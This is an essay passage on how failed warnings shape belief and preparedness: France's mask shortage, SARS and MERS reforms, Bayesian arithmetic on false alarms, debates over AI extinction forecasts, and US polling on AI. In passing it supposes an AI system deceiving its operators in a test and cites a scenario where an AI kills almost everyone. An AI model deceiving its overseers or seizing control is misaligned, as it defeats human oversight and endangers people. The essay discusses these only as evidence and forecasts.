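Both houses of parliament opened inquiries, and police questioned senior officials from Bachelot's ministry, though without result. Bachelot was widely ridiculed. In July 2020 a parliamentary committee asked her whether this had led later governments to do too little (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot*, 2020). She answered that the attacks had been so violent and unjust that she could understand why some of her successors were afraid. She said they had perhaps decided that doing too much was riskier than doing too little.

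### How the masks disappeared

France had begun stockpiling masks in 2005, when bird flu was killing a high proportion of the few people who caught it. Xavier Bertrand, then health minister, bought them from French factories after his Chinese counterpart warned him that China would serve its own people first in an epidemic. The stock consisted of surgical masks, meant mainly to stop sick people infecting others, and FFP2 masks, which fit tightly and protect the wearer. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, traced what happened to both in its inquiry into Covid-19.

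| | Surgical masks | FFP2 masks |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | about 1 billion | 700 million |
| 2016 | about 750 million | 0.7 million |
| End of 2019 | about 100 million usable | under 1 million |

Bachelot told her hearing that the total had reached 2.2 billion, because she added 500 million masks at the end of the 2009 pandemic.

The stock of FFP2 masks ran out first, because officials destroyed expired masks and did not replace them after the last deliveries in 2011. Health officials later cited two documents to justify this. In 2011 the government's public health advisers recommended FFP2 masks for fewer occupations, and in 2013 the national security secretariat reminded employers that they were responsible for protecting their own staff. The Sénat rejects the justification, because the advisers had explicitly recommended keeping both kinds of mask in the national stock. Officials also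 never checked whether hospitals and other employers had bought their own.

The government kept most of the surgical masks until 2018. A new standard in 2014 had limited the bacteria allowed in such masks, but the government waited four years to have the old ones tested. When the results came back, officials declared 613 million masks unusable and ordered them destroyed. Marisol Touraine, a former health minister, told the Sénat that in tests in April 2020, some of the condemned masks still filtered almost as well as new ones.

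The director general of health, Jérôme Salomon, told the public health agency to buy only 50 million replacement masks, with another 50 million if money allowed. The agency took more than eight months to place the order. An expert group under the infectious disease specialist Jean-Paul Stahl had recommended planning for a billion masks. Salomon pressed the agency to reword the group's report so that it described a need for a billion masks without implying that the state should store them. Neither he nor the agency told the health minister, Agnès Buzyn, how few masks were left. She found out in January 2020.

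By the end of March 2020, French health workers needed about 40 million masks a week, so the 100 million usable masks would have lasted two and a half weeks. The 735 million surgical masks in the stock at the start of 2018 would have lasted about 18 weeks if they had all been usable. The government rationed masks, and many family doctors, nurses and care home staff went without. Supplies recovered in late April and May.

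### Did fear of another embarrassment cause the shortage?

Didier Houssin, who led France's pandemic preparations from 2005 to 2011, has given the most direct evidence that it did. He told the Sénat that the government had "more or less abandoned" its planning for political and financial reasons. Critics thought it had done too much between 2005 and 2009, he said, so it had to stop investing in preparation. Houssin was well placed to know, but he and Bachelot both had an interest in this explanation, since it shifts the blame for the shortage to their critics.

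The scandal's timing fits the decline in FFP2 masks better than the decline in surgical masks. The government stopped replacing FFP2 masks soon after the scandal, but it kept more than 700 million surgical masks for another eight years. Salomon made his decision under a different president, and he wrote in a 2019 email that he wanted to avoid hasty purchases that might cause difficulties, "including on the budget". He may also have had 2009 in mind, but he did not mention it.

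Money alone does not convincingly explain the shortage of surgical masks. Before the pandemic they were a few cents each, so a billion would have cost perhaps €30 million to €50 million, less than a tenth of what was spent on the 2009 vaccination campaign. But officials have to weigh a stockpile against more visible needs every year. In 2016 the government merged the small agency that managed the stock into a much larger one, Santé publique France. Bachelot argued that when one body handles both everyday business and emergency preparation, everyday business always takes priority. An inquiry by the Assemblée nationale also criticised the merger for weakening the logistics of emergency supply.

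François Bourdillon, who led the merged agency until 2019, gave another explanation. He said many of the people involved did not believe masks were useful for the general public, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ex-patron de Santé publique France déplore que des décideurs n'aient pas cru*. Many Western health authorities shared that view until the spring of 2020.

Experience elsewhere also suggests that stocks can run down without a scandal. The United States handed out about 85 million N95 masks, the American equivalent of FFP2, during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced them. Ontario is a more telling case, because its stock ran down even after a real disaster rather than a false alarm. SARS, a severe coronavirus disease, killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, nearly all of them in Ontario. The province then bought 55 million N95 masks, but by 2017 most of its emergency supplies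 had expired.

One effect of 2009 on French policy can be shown without relying on anyone's memory of their motives. In 2012 the director general of health proposed delaying new purchases of FFP2 masks until 2014, partly because hospitals had used so few during the pandemic. They had kept only 48 million of the 180 million sent out. Their use in a mild pandemic was a poor guide to what they would need in a severe one. Officials had treated a mild event as a test of their precautions, much as people in the hurricane experiments took a lucky escape as evidence of safety.

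Fear of blame therefore probably contributed to the decline in planning after 2010, but there is only weak evidence that it caused the decisions of 2018. Expiry dates, unclear responsibility and doubts about masks could have caused the shortage even without that fear. The main effect of the 2009 pandemic may have been to make a large stock harder to defend when these other pressures arose.

### What SARS and MERS taught

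At the start of 2020, people in Taiwan and South Korea still remembered outbreaks that officials had failed to contain. SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003 after spreading through hospitals, and the government sealed off one Taipei hospital with more than a thousand people inside. The government then created a permanent epidemic command centre and gave itself stronger legal powers. On 31 December 2019, the day China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers.

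South Korea had only a few cases of SARS, but it learned from a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a related and deadlier disease. One infected traveller started the outbreak, which reached 186 cases and killed 38 people. The government at first refused to name the affected hospitals. Parliament later gave disease investigators stronger powers, and regulators gained a way to approve tests quickly in an emergency. In late January 2020 officials asked companies to develop tests for the new coronavirus, and about a week later regulators approved the first one.

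By the end of 2020, Covid-19 had killed 7 people in Taiwan, about 900 in South Korea and more than 64,000 in France. France's larger population accounts for little of the gap. Border controls, geography and the number of early infections all affected the death tolls, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of past outbreaks. The new laws and institutions are better evidence, because governments created them in direct response to SARS and MERS.

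Both countries had also been through the mild pandemic of 2009 and still prepared for later outbreaks. But a bad outbreak did not prepare them for everything. South Korea had reformed testing and tracing, where it had failed in 2015, but it ran short of masks in February 2020 and limited people to two a week in March. Together with Ontario's expired supplies, this suggests that a disaster improves preparation more reliably when it leads to permanent laws and staff than when it leads to a single large purchase.

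### Did the public or the officials stop believing?

The effect of 1976 on public trust is hard to trace. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the programme had little effect on general opinion, but admitted that nobody had good information. In 2009 American officials studied the lessons of 1976. They ordered vaccine first and decided later whether to use it, keeping the two decisions separate as Alexander had wanted. Even so, *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) found a gap between the government's messages and the public's view of whether the vaccine was safe and worth having. About 80 million Americans took it, roughly twice as many as in 1976, which is evidence against a lasting collapse of trust.

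Signs of public distrust are stronger in France. In national health surveys, the share of adults who favoured vaccination fell from about 90% in 2005 to about 60% in 2010, and was only 75% in 2016. Flu vaccination among elderly and chronically ill people also fell after 2009 and stayed lower for years. But many people had refused the pandemic vaccine in autumn 2009, before they could know that the pandemic would be mild. They doubted the vaccine's safety and disliked the campaign, so the false alarm alone does not explain their distrust. They also distrusted vaccines more than warnings. Most French people stayed at home in spring 2020, but this is weak evidence that they believed the danger was real, because they also faced the threat of fines.

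The evidence that officials discounted later warnings is stronger, at least in France, where it includes testimony from those involved and a record of the purchases they postponed. Such discounting can do harm even when the public still heeds warnings, because families who react within a day still cannot build up a national stockpile. Officials also have a personal reason to be cautious about preparing. Sencer lost his post after acting on a danger that never arrived, and Bachelot was mocked for years, while the officials who let the masks run out faced hard questions only because a pandemic followed.

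## How far should failed warnings lower belief in the next one?

The senators who mocked health officials after the swine flu scare of 1976 treated one false alarm as evidence about the next warning. That can be sensible, because a source that is often wrong deserves less trust. How much trust it should lose depends largely on how confident its failed warnings were. Ten failed forecasts of near-certain disaster should lower trust far more than ten that gave disaster a one-in-ten chance. Many people now doubt warnings about AI because earlier generations predicted catastrophes that never came, and we can use the same reasoning to test whether their doubt is justified.

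### The argument from past failures

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compares the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade with similar predictions from the past century. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After that war H. G. Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close at hand. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. The Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. Mueller says people then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism before they became alarmed about AI.

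Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds fears that radioactive fallout would sterilise the Earth, that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s, and that industry would run out of metals. It finds no popular fear of this kind before the First World War, even during the Industrial Revolution. The magazine accepts that people should judge each prediction's reasoning separately from the trend.

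A list like this proves only that people can be wrong. The argument is stronger if something would keep producing warnings whether or not the dangers were real. The psychologist Amy Orben describes such a process in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million by 1940. People had similar worries about novels in the eighteenth century, and later about comic books, television, video games and social media.

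Orben divides the cycle into four stages. A technology spreads quickly, especially among the young, and people blame it for wider social changes. Politicians take up the worry, which lets them look tough on an industry, and they ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no shared theory connecting the new technology to the previous one. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the worry shifts to it.

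If most new technologies cause alarm, alarm is weak evidence of danger. Suppose that 5% of new technologies are seriously harmful, and that people are alarmed by 95% of the harmful ones and 80% of the harmless ones. Learning that people are alarmed by a technology then raises the chance that it is harmful from 5% to only 5.9%. This is the strongest form of the argument from past failures, but it applies to the fact that people are worried, not to their reasons. If an AI system deceived its operators in a test, that would be a different kind of evidence, because a safe system is less likely to do this than a harmful one.

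Orben's paper also gives the argument less support than its popular versions suggest. In her account, public concern about a technology usually fades because people start worrying about a newer one, so a forgotten fear may never have been properly tested. Her account also implies that research rarely settles the question as neatly as it does in *Types of Moral Panic Papers* (2021), a Pessimist's Archive cartoon based on her work, in which one imaginary paper asks whether novels corrupt children, the next finds that they don't, and another asks whether films do.

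She also doesn't think every such fear is false. She writes that seriously harmful technologies may not exist yet but are "just a matter of time", and complains that research is too slow to catch them. She and a colleague later made the same complaint about AI in the journal *Science*, according to the University of Cambridge. Her examples mostly concern children's leisure, so they are a better guide to fears about chatbots and homework than to fears about human extinction.

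### Ten warnings without a disaster

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much trust a source should lose when its warnings fail. Suppose a source is either reliable, so that each of its warnings carries a 10% chance of disaster, or alarmist, so that each carries a 0.1% chance. A listener who thinks the two equally likely should put the chance of disaster after the first warning at 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1%, or about 5%.

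Ten warnings then pass without a disaster. The probability of ten failures in a row is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 for a reliable source and 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990 for an alarmist one. Since the listener began with even odds, the probability that the source is reliable is now:

0.349 ÷ (0.349 + 0.990) ≈ 0.26

After ten failures, belief that the source is reliable has fallen from 50% to 26%, and the estimated chance that disaster will follow the next warning has fallen from about 5% to 2.7%. The estimate has only roughly halved because even a reliable source in this example is wrong nine times out of ten, and will produce a run of ten failures about a third of the time.

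The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Record | Belief that the source is reliable | Chance of disaster at the next warning |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings yet | 50% | 5.1% |
| Ten failures | 26% | 2.7% |
| Ten failures, when precautions would have stopped 80% of real disasters | 45% | 4.6% if nobody takes precautions |
| One failure, when a reliable warning means a 90% chance | 9% | 8.3%, down from 45% |

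How much a failed warning should lower belief in the next one depends most on how confident the forecaster was. A forecaster like Morgenthau, who leaves almost no room for doubt, loses nearly all credibility after one clear failure. Mueller complains that people who warn about AI have been more "cagey". If humanity is still here in ten years, he writes, those who gave a 10% chance of extinction can announce that they were 90% right. The arithmetic supports him, because one failed forecast of 10% lowers the probability that a source is reliable only from 50% to 47%.

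Someone who thinks the chance is 10% is being honest in saying so, and shouldn't say 90% just to make the claim easier to test. But others can reasonably ask for a deadline and some predictions about the years before it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes both. In its darker ending, an AI system kills almost everyone in mid-2030 after three months of covering the land with factories.

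Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario, separately puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving a date, according to the psychologist Steven Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). If that estimate had a deadline and humanity passed it safely, a 50% belief that Alexander was a reliable forecaster would fall to between 40% and 44%. Without a deadline, no number of safe years would count as a failure. Pinker doubts the extinction forecasts, but the summary of his earlier *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) says that the dangers of AI are real and that "doomerism" may be counterproductive.

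In judging a failed warning, the precautions people took matter almost as much as the confidence of the forecast. Several of the failed predictions Palladium cites concern pollution, and the magazine says most wealthy countries required industry to clean up during the 1970s. If warnings helped to bring about those rules, the cleaner air that followed is weak evidence against the people who gave them. Mueller himself quotes with approval a newspaper editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If restraint prevented a nuclear war, the people who warned of one may have been right about the danger. Luck may also have helped to prevent one. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite alert of American missiles was false.

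As with the year 2000 bug, a claim that precautions worked needs independent support, and so does the 80% figure in the table. Nobody has good evidence of how many AI disasters precautions have prevented.

The example also assumes that all ten warnings came from one source. Mueller's list combines a politician, a novelist and a political scientist, who warned about different things in different decades. Morgenthau's mistake about the stability of the Cold War is very weak evidence about whether a computer scientist understands AI. It may reflect a general human tendency to predict catastrophe, but that is a weaker reason to doubt the next warning, so belief should fall by less than it would if one person had made all ten mistakes.

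### When a doubtful warning is still worth acting on

A listener can think a source is probably alarmist and still be right to act on its next warning. The mayor beneath the volcano and the town salting its roads both followed what forecasters call the cost-loss rule. It says to take a precaution when

probability of disaster > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would avoid.

If a precaution costs 1% of the loss it would avoid, it is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. After ten failed warnings, the chance in the example is still 2.7%, so the listener should act despite being 74% sure that the source is alarmist. The chance falls below 1% only after 23 failed warnings in a row.

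A more expensive precaution, costing 5% of the loss, is barely worth taking at the first warning, when the chance is 5.05%. After one failed warning the chance drops to 4.8%, and the precaution is no longer worth taking. The same record of false alarms can therefore be a good reason to refuse an expensive measure but not a cheap one. People who agree about the probability of disaster could reasonably support requiring companies to test AI systems before release but oppose halting AI research for a decade, because a halt would cost much more.

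The rule has limits. A precaution that only halves the chance of disaster is worth half as much as one that eliminates it. Spending an amount equal to 1% of the possible loss on each of ten warnings also adds up to 10% of that loss, but if the source is alarmist, the ten warnings together carry only about a 1% chance of disaster. It is therefore worth spending money to find out whether the source is alarmist.

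The rule also becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If human extinction counts as a nearly unlimited loss, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any expense, and anyone could demand money by inventing a large enough threat. Philosophers call this Pascalian reasoning, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. Alexander admits in a 2024 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that nobody has a good theory of where such reasoning begins. A 2.7% chance is too high to count as Pascalian, since people routinely insure against less likely losses. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion has a much better reason to ignore the arithmetic.

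### How many alarms were false?

The figures of 10% and 0.1% were invented. To replace them with real ones, we would need a base rate, meaning how often warnings of a given kind have proved right in the past. The closest thing to a systematic count comes from a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency. In a chapter called *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed cases of governments regulating harmless things. The precautionary principle is the idea that authorities should act against a suspected danger without waiting for proof.

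Under the study's strict test, a warning counted as a false alarm only if a government had restricted or otherwise acted against the suspected danger, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the danger was not real. This evidence came first from reviews by international bodies, then from national ones, and from individual studies only when there were no such reviews.

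| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| No government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four genuine cases were all American. The government ordered warning labels for saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now think the mechanism behind those cancers does not matter in humans. Officials expected a fungus to destroy much of the 1971 maize harvest, as it had the year before, and farmers planted extra. The fungus returned but did far less damage, probably because of the weather. The other two were the 1976 swine flu programme and official reluctance to let companies sterilise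 food with radiation.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". An obvious objection is that they favoured precaution, since their chapter appeared in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a series that mostly collects cases of governments acting too late. Cambridge Network sums up the opposing view, that the precautionary principle is a blunt instrument for killing off new technologies. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published their full list so that others could try.

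Several of Hansen and Tickner's choices do lower their count of false alarms. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, from a study of 12 children, that the MMR vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and *The Lancet* eventually retracted the paper. This false alarm led British parents to refuse a useful vaccine, but Hansen and Tickner leave it out because no government restricted the vaccine. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of regulation, but much less sense when estimating how often warnings are wrong.

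The "real risk" category also includes risks that were exaggerated. Acid rain is in it because an official assessment found damage to some sensitive forests high in the mountains of the eastern United States, but the same assessment found no known harm to most forests. A warning can be right that a danger exists but greatly overstate its size, and many people suspect this of warnings about AI.

Some of the uncertain cases have also become clearer since 2013. In a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization, Ken Karipidis and colleagues found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. If all 32 uncertain cases and all 11 without regulation were false alarms, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, or from 5% of the list to 53%. The list contains only warnings that somebody had already called false, so neither percentage is a base rate.

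This selection strengthens the chapter's argument in one respect. Most of the 88 cases came from a few publications whose authors wanted to expose needless alarm, so they should have been strong examples of false alarms. Yet they included the hole in the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, both real hazards. Even a reader who distrusts half of Hansen and Tickner's verdicts has reason to be wary of lists of false alarms compiled by people arguing against regulation.

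### How a list gets its members

Lists of failed predictions about the end of the world have a simpler problem, because their compilers leave out warnings that came true. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the American think tank CSIS, dismisses fear of AI as one more panic after many mistaken ones. It begins with a 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine. The agency's *Late Lessons* series has the reverse problem, because its editors looked for warnings that people should have heeded. Someone who read only one kind of list would conclude that warnings are nearly always false or nearly always true, depending on the list.

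Alexander explains in his 2024 post why an example is weak evidence when someone has searched for it. Suppose someone says Russia will win a war because it has good tanks. If they picked tanks at random from a hundred things that matter in war, the good tanks would be slight evidence that Russia will win. If they searched all hundred for a Russian advantage, the tanks would be almost no evidence, because even the weaker side is bound to lead in something. A failed prediction found by searching for failed predictions is equally weak evidence against the next warning.

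Deciding which predictions failed is also hard, because a forecaster can get the scale of a disaster wrong and still have given a warning worth heeding. Baldwin appears on Mueller's list because European civilisation survived the Second World War. But the war came within seven years of his warning, aircraft destroyed cities, and by Palladium's estimate about 7% of Europe's population died. CSIS includes a pundit's 2019 prediction about how many people the next pandemic would kill. Covid-19 appeared within months and had killed about 15 million people by the end of 2021, according to the World Health Organization.

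To calculate a fair base rate, researchers would have to collect warnings before anyone knew the outcome and decide in advance what would count as success. They would also need to record how confidently each warning was stated and what people did about it. Alexander places this task "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'". The task would be easier for predictions with deadlines than for warnings about the fate of civilisation, which are too few to give a precise rate.

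### Which past cases resemble AI?

Without a fair sample, both sides argue from individual cases. According to algon33 in *the doomers were right*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has compared fears of an AI catastrophe to old fears about coffee. Alexander wrote his 2024 post in reply to an online version of this comparison, which he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument. He objects that one mistaken fear is no evidence that another is mistaken. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which killed or poisoned a great many. He argues that anyone who uses past panics as a guide would have to show that people panic needlessly more often than they worry too little.

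Alexander finds the same weakness in an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That example shows only that an expert was once wrong to call something impossible. Alexander adds that the fear of coffee had some basis. Kings worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and people who met in them did help to bring about revolutions in England and France.

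Alexander's counterexamples need sorting, though, because a count of how often warnings come true should exclude disasters that nobody predicted, even if those disasters may show that people are generally too relaxed. Leaded petrol belongs in the count because Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, correctly warned about it in 1925 and was ignored. Alexander's list includes growing tension in Europe before 1914 and the painkiller OxyContin, and someone would have to check who warned of what, and when, in each case.

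A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied to his post that people who argue by analogy should at least use close analogies. In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) offers a closer one than coffee. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Four years later *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model called World3 to forecast environmental collapse. Recht thinks AI forecasters make the same mistake of extending an exponential curve and presenting it in charts that give it an "illusory objectivity".

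This comparison is useful because it concerns how the forecasts were made, not just how gloomy they were. Ehrlich underestimated how much farmers could increase their harvests, and an AI forecaster might likewise overlook something that will slow progress. But some exponential trends last for decades, as growth in the number of transistors on a chip did. The comparison also doesn't weaken arguments for danger that don't depend on extrapolating a trend, such as the claim that nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its makers.

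Much of the dispute is about whether people would get a second chance. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. Of the 209 conclusions about extinction, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and much less in their values. LeCun argued that throughout history people have developed countermeasures to new technologies. In a separate episode, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that people can recover from a failure of cybersecurity but not from extinction. Koçak and colleagues did not judge who was right.

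Whether people can learn from early failures is a better test of an analogy between AI and an older technology than whether both are machines. Engineers made aircraft safe largely by studying crashes. If AI systems also fail in small, visible ways before they can fail disastrously, the long record of technologies that people learned to manage is a good reason for hope. That record is much less relevant if the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover, because it consists of dangers that people were able to learn from.

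In the earlier example every warning carried the same risk, but the danger may instead grow with each step. Alexander compares this to someone taking rising doses of an untested drug while a friend warns that each might be unsafe. Doses of 100, 250 and 500 milligrams do no harm, so the person stops listening, takes 1,000 and dies. The three safe doses did not refute the friend's warning that the next one might be unsafe. Companies keep building more capable AI systems, so the safe release of one is only limited evidence that the next will be safe.

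One commenter on Astral Codex Ten accused Alexander of starting from the conclusion that failed predictions about AI don't matter and working backwards to an argument. The complaint has some force, because no outcome could prove wrong a friend who objects to every dose. Safe doses do count against anyone who was confident that they would be fatal. People who warn about each new AI system could answer the complaint by saying beforehand what result would reassure them, just as Neustadt and Fineberg wanted health planners to say what evidence would change their minds.

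### Nobody survives to record an extinction

Only a species that has survived can compile a list of failed doomsday predictions. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this distorts the historical record. People cannot discover a past event that would have prevented their own existence, so counting past events makes the deadliest kinds seem rarer than they are. The paper is mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions.

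If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 10% chance of a catastrophe that only one planet in ten survives, the catastrophe would, on average, strike 100 planets and leave survivors on 10 of them. Historians would then remain on 910 planets, and only 10 of those, or 1.1%, would have the catastrophe in their records. Historians who took 1.1% as the risk would underestimate it about ninefold. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, historians would find no cases of it.

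The same reasoning would apply if the ten warnings in the example had all been of extinction. Anyone able to look back on them would find that all ten had failed, whether the source was reliable or alarmist. The record would then be no evidence about the source's reliability, and belief that the source was reliable should stay at 50% instead of falling to 26%.

Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that the record is biased in this way. One reply is that survival is itself evidence. If 1,000 civilisations heard ten warnings from a reliable source and another 1,000 heard ten from an alarmist, about 349 of the first group and 990 of the second would still exist. The chance that a survivor's source was reliable is therefore 26% again. The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The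 prisoner could not have observed the other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen had missed on purpose.

The critics have the better case for warnings within living memory. Someone who heard Morgenthau's forecast in 1979 and is alive today did not know then whether it would come true, and has learned something since. Events before humans existed are harder to reason about, because nobody was waiting to see what would happen, and philosophers still disagree about what people can infer from their own existence.

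This kind of selection can't explain most of the failed predictions on the sceptics' lists, because the famines Ehrlich expected, or a war on the scale Baldwin feared, would have left plenty of people to write about them.

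## What do people believe about the risks of AI, and how firmly?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, though few people study the record of past warnings before deciding what to think about it. It is easy to read too much into these answers, because someone can worry about AI while thinking a disaster unlikely, and can tell a pollster they are worried without ever letting it affect their vote.

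Comparable polling on AI over many years is rare, according to the research website Our World in Data. Some of the best comes from the United States, which is not typical. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report lower concern than in the United States in many of the 24 other countries where the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked similar questions.

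### Five years of the same question

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the full series of results.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
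| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but the national figure has barely moved.

Large shifts in concern about AI among particular groups have cancelled out. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Jobs may partly explain the rise among young adults, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

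The question mentions only "daily life", so a parent worried about chatbots doing homework gives the same answer as someone who fears extinction. Pew's series is a good measure of general unease about AI but shows little about which dangers people have in mind.

### What a change of wording can do

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent American surveys that used random samples. In every one, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the answer options offered.

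Pew asks how people feel about AI and offers a middle answer. In 2026, 37% chose it, while 52% gave a negative answer and 9% a positive one. When Quinnipiac University asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. The negative shares are similar but Quinnipiac's positive share is much larger, so many people who choose a middle answer may be mild optimists, though a question about feelings also differs from one about expected harm.

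Wording affects answers about extinction even more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). When YouGov asked six months earlier about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned.

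Opinion may have shifted in those six months, but the questions are too different to tell. Almost anything "could potentially" threaten survival, and a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned. Roser is probably right that the 73% means most Americans believe there is a risk, but it doesn't show how large they think the risk is. The same poll found that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself.

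Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the question, 3% agreed. YouGov also recruits its participants from an opt-in panel, so its trends over time are more reliable than its exact percentages.

### How worry about AI became partisan

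The share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, the share hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%.

Pew found that Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats from 2021 until 2025, when Democrats caught up (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

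| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% | 49% |

Pew collected the 2026 answers in June, so this gap opened before AI researchers' warnings became front-page news in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reported a poll from later that month, found a wider gap on a stronger question, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans saying the risks of AI were very serious.

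The legal scholar Dan Kahan has studied how opinions about a danger become markers of party identity. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it can lose their respect. So once an opinion has become a sign of loyalty, people have a reason to interpret evidence as supporting their group's view. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition.

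In a 2012 study of 1,540 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that the people who were best at science and mathematics were the most divided along cultural lines over climate change, which is evidence against the idea that ignorance causes the disagreement. Kahan also argues that such divisions are avoidable. American states began requiring the vaccine against hepatitis B, which can spread through sex, with little controversy. The vaccine against HPV, which is also sexually transmitted, became a partisan issue after its manufacturer campaigned for state legislatures to require it for schoolgirls, and many parents first heard of it through that political fight.

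Kahan's account partly fits AI. The two parties swapped positions within three years, too fast for basic values to have changed, but the presidency changed hands in that time. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024 but very different ones by 2026, under an administration that favours rapid development. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports another reversal: in February 2026, Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. That reversal may have nothing to do with group loyalty, however, because a Democrat can reasonably trust one administration to regulate AI and not the next.

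Kahan's account fits less well in other respects. The seven-point gap in Pew's question is small compared with the one over climate change, which 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called a major threat in a 2022 Pew survey. Voters also don't clearly favour either party on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast but few thought either party would handle it better. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead on that measure. None of these polls tested Kahan's most distinctive prediction, that the best-informed people on each side would be the furthest apart.

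Democrats may also have more to lose from AI. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* examined where the workers most exposed to AI live and how they vote, and Bove (2026) reports in *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem* that the most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024. As AI became better at office work, people in those counties had good reason to worry more. But this doesn't explain why Republicans became less worried after 2023, and it is a poor explanation for fear of extinction, which would affect Republican counties too.

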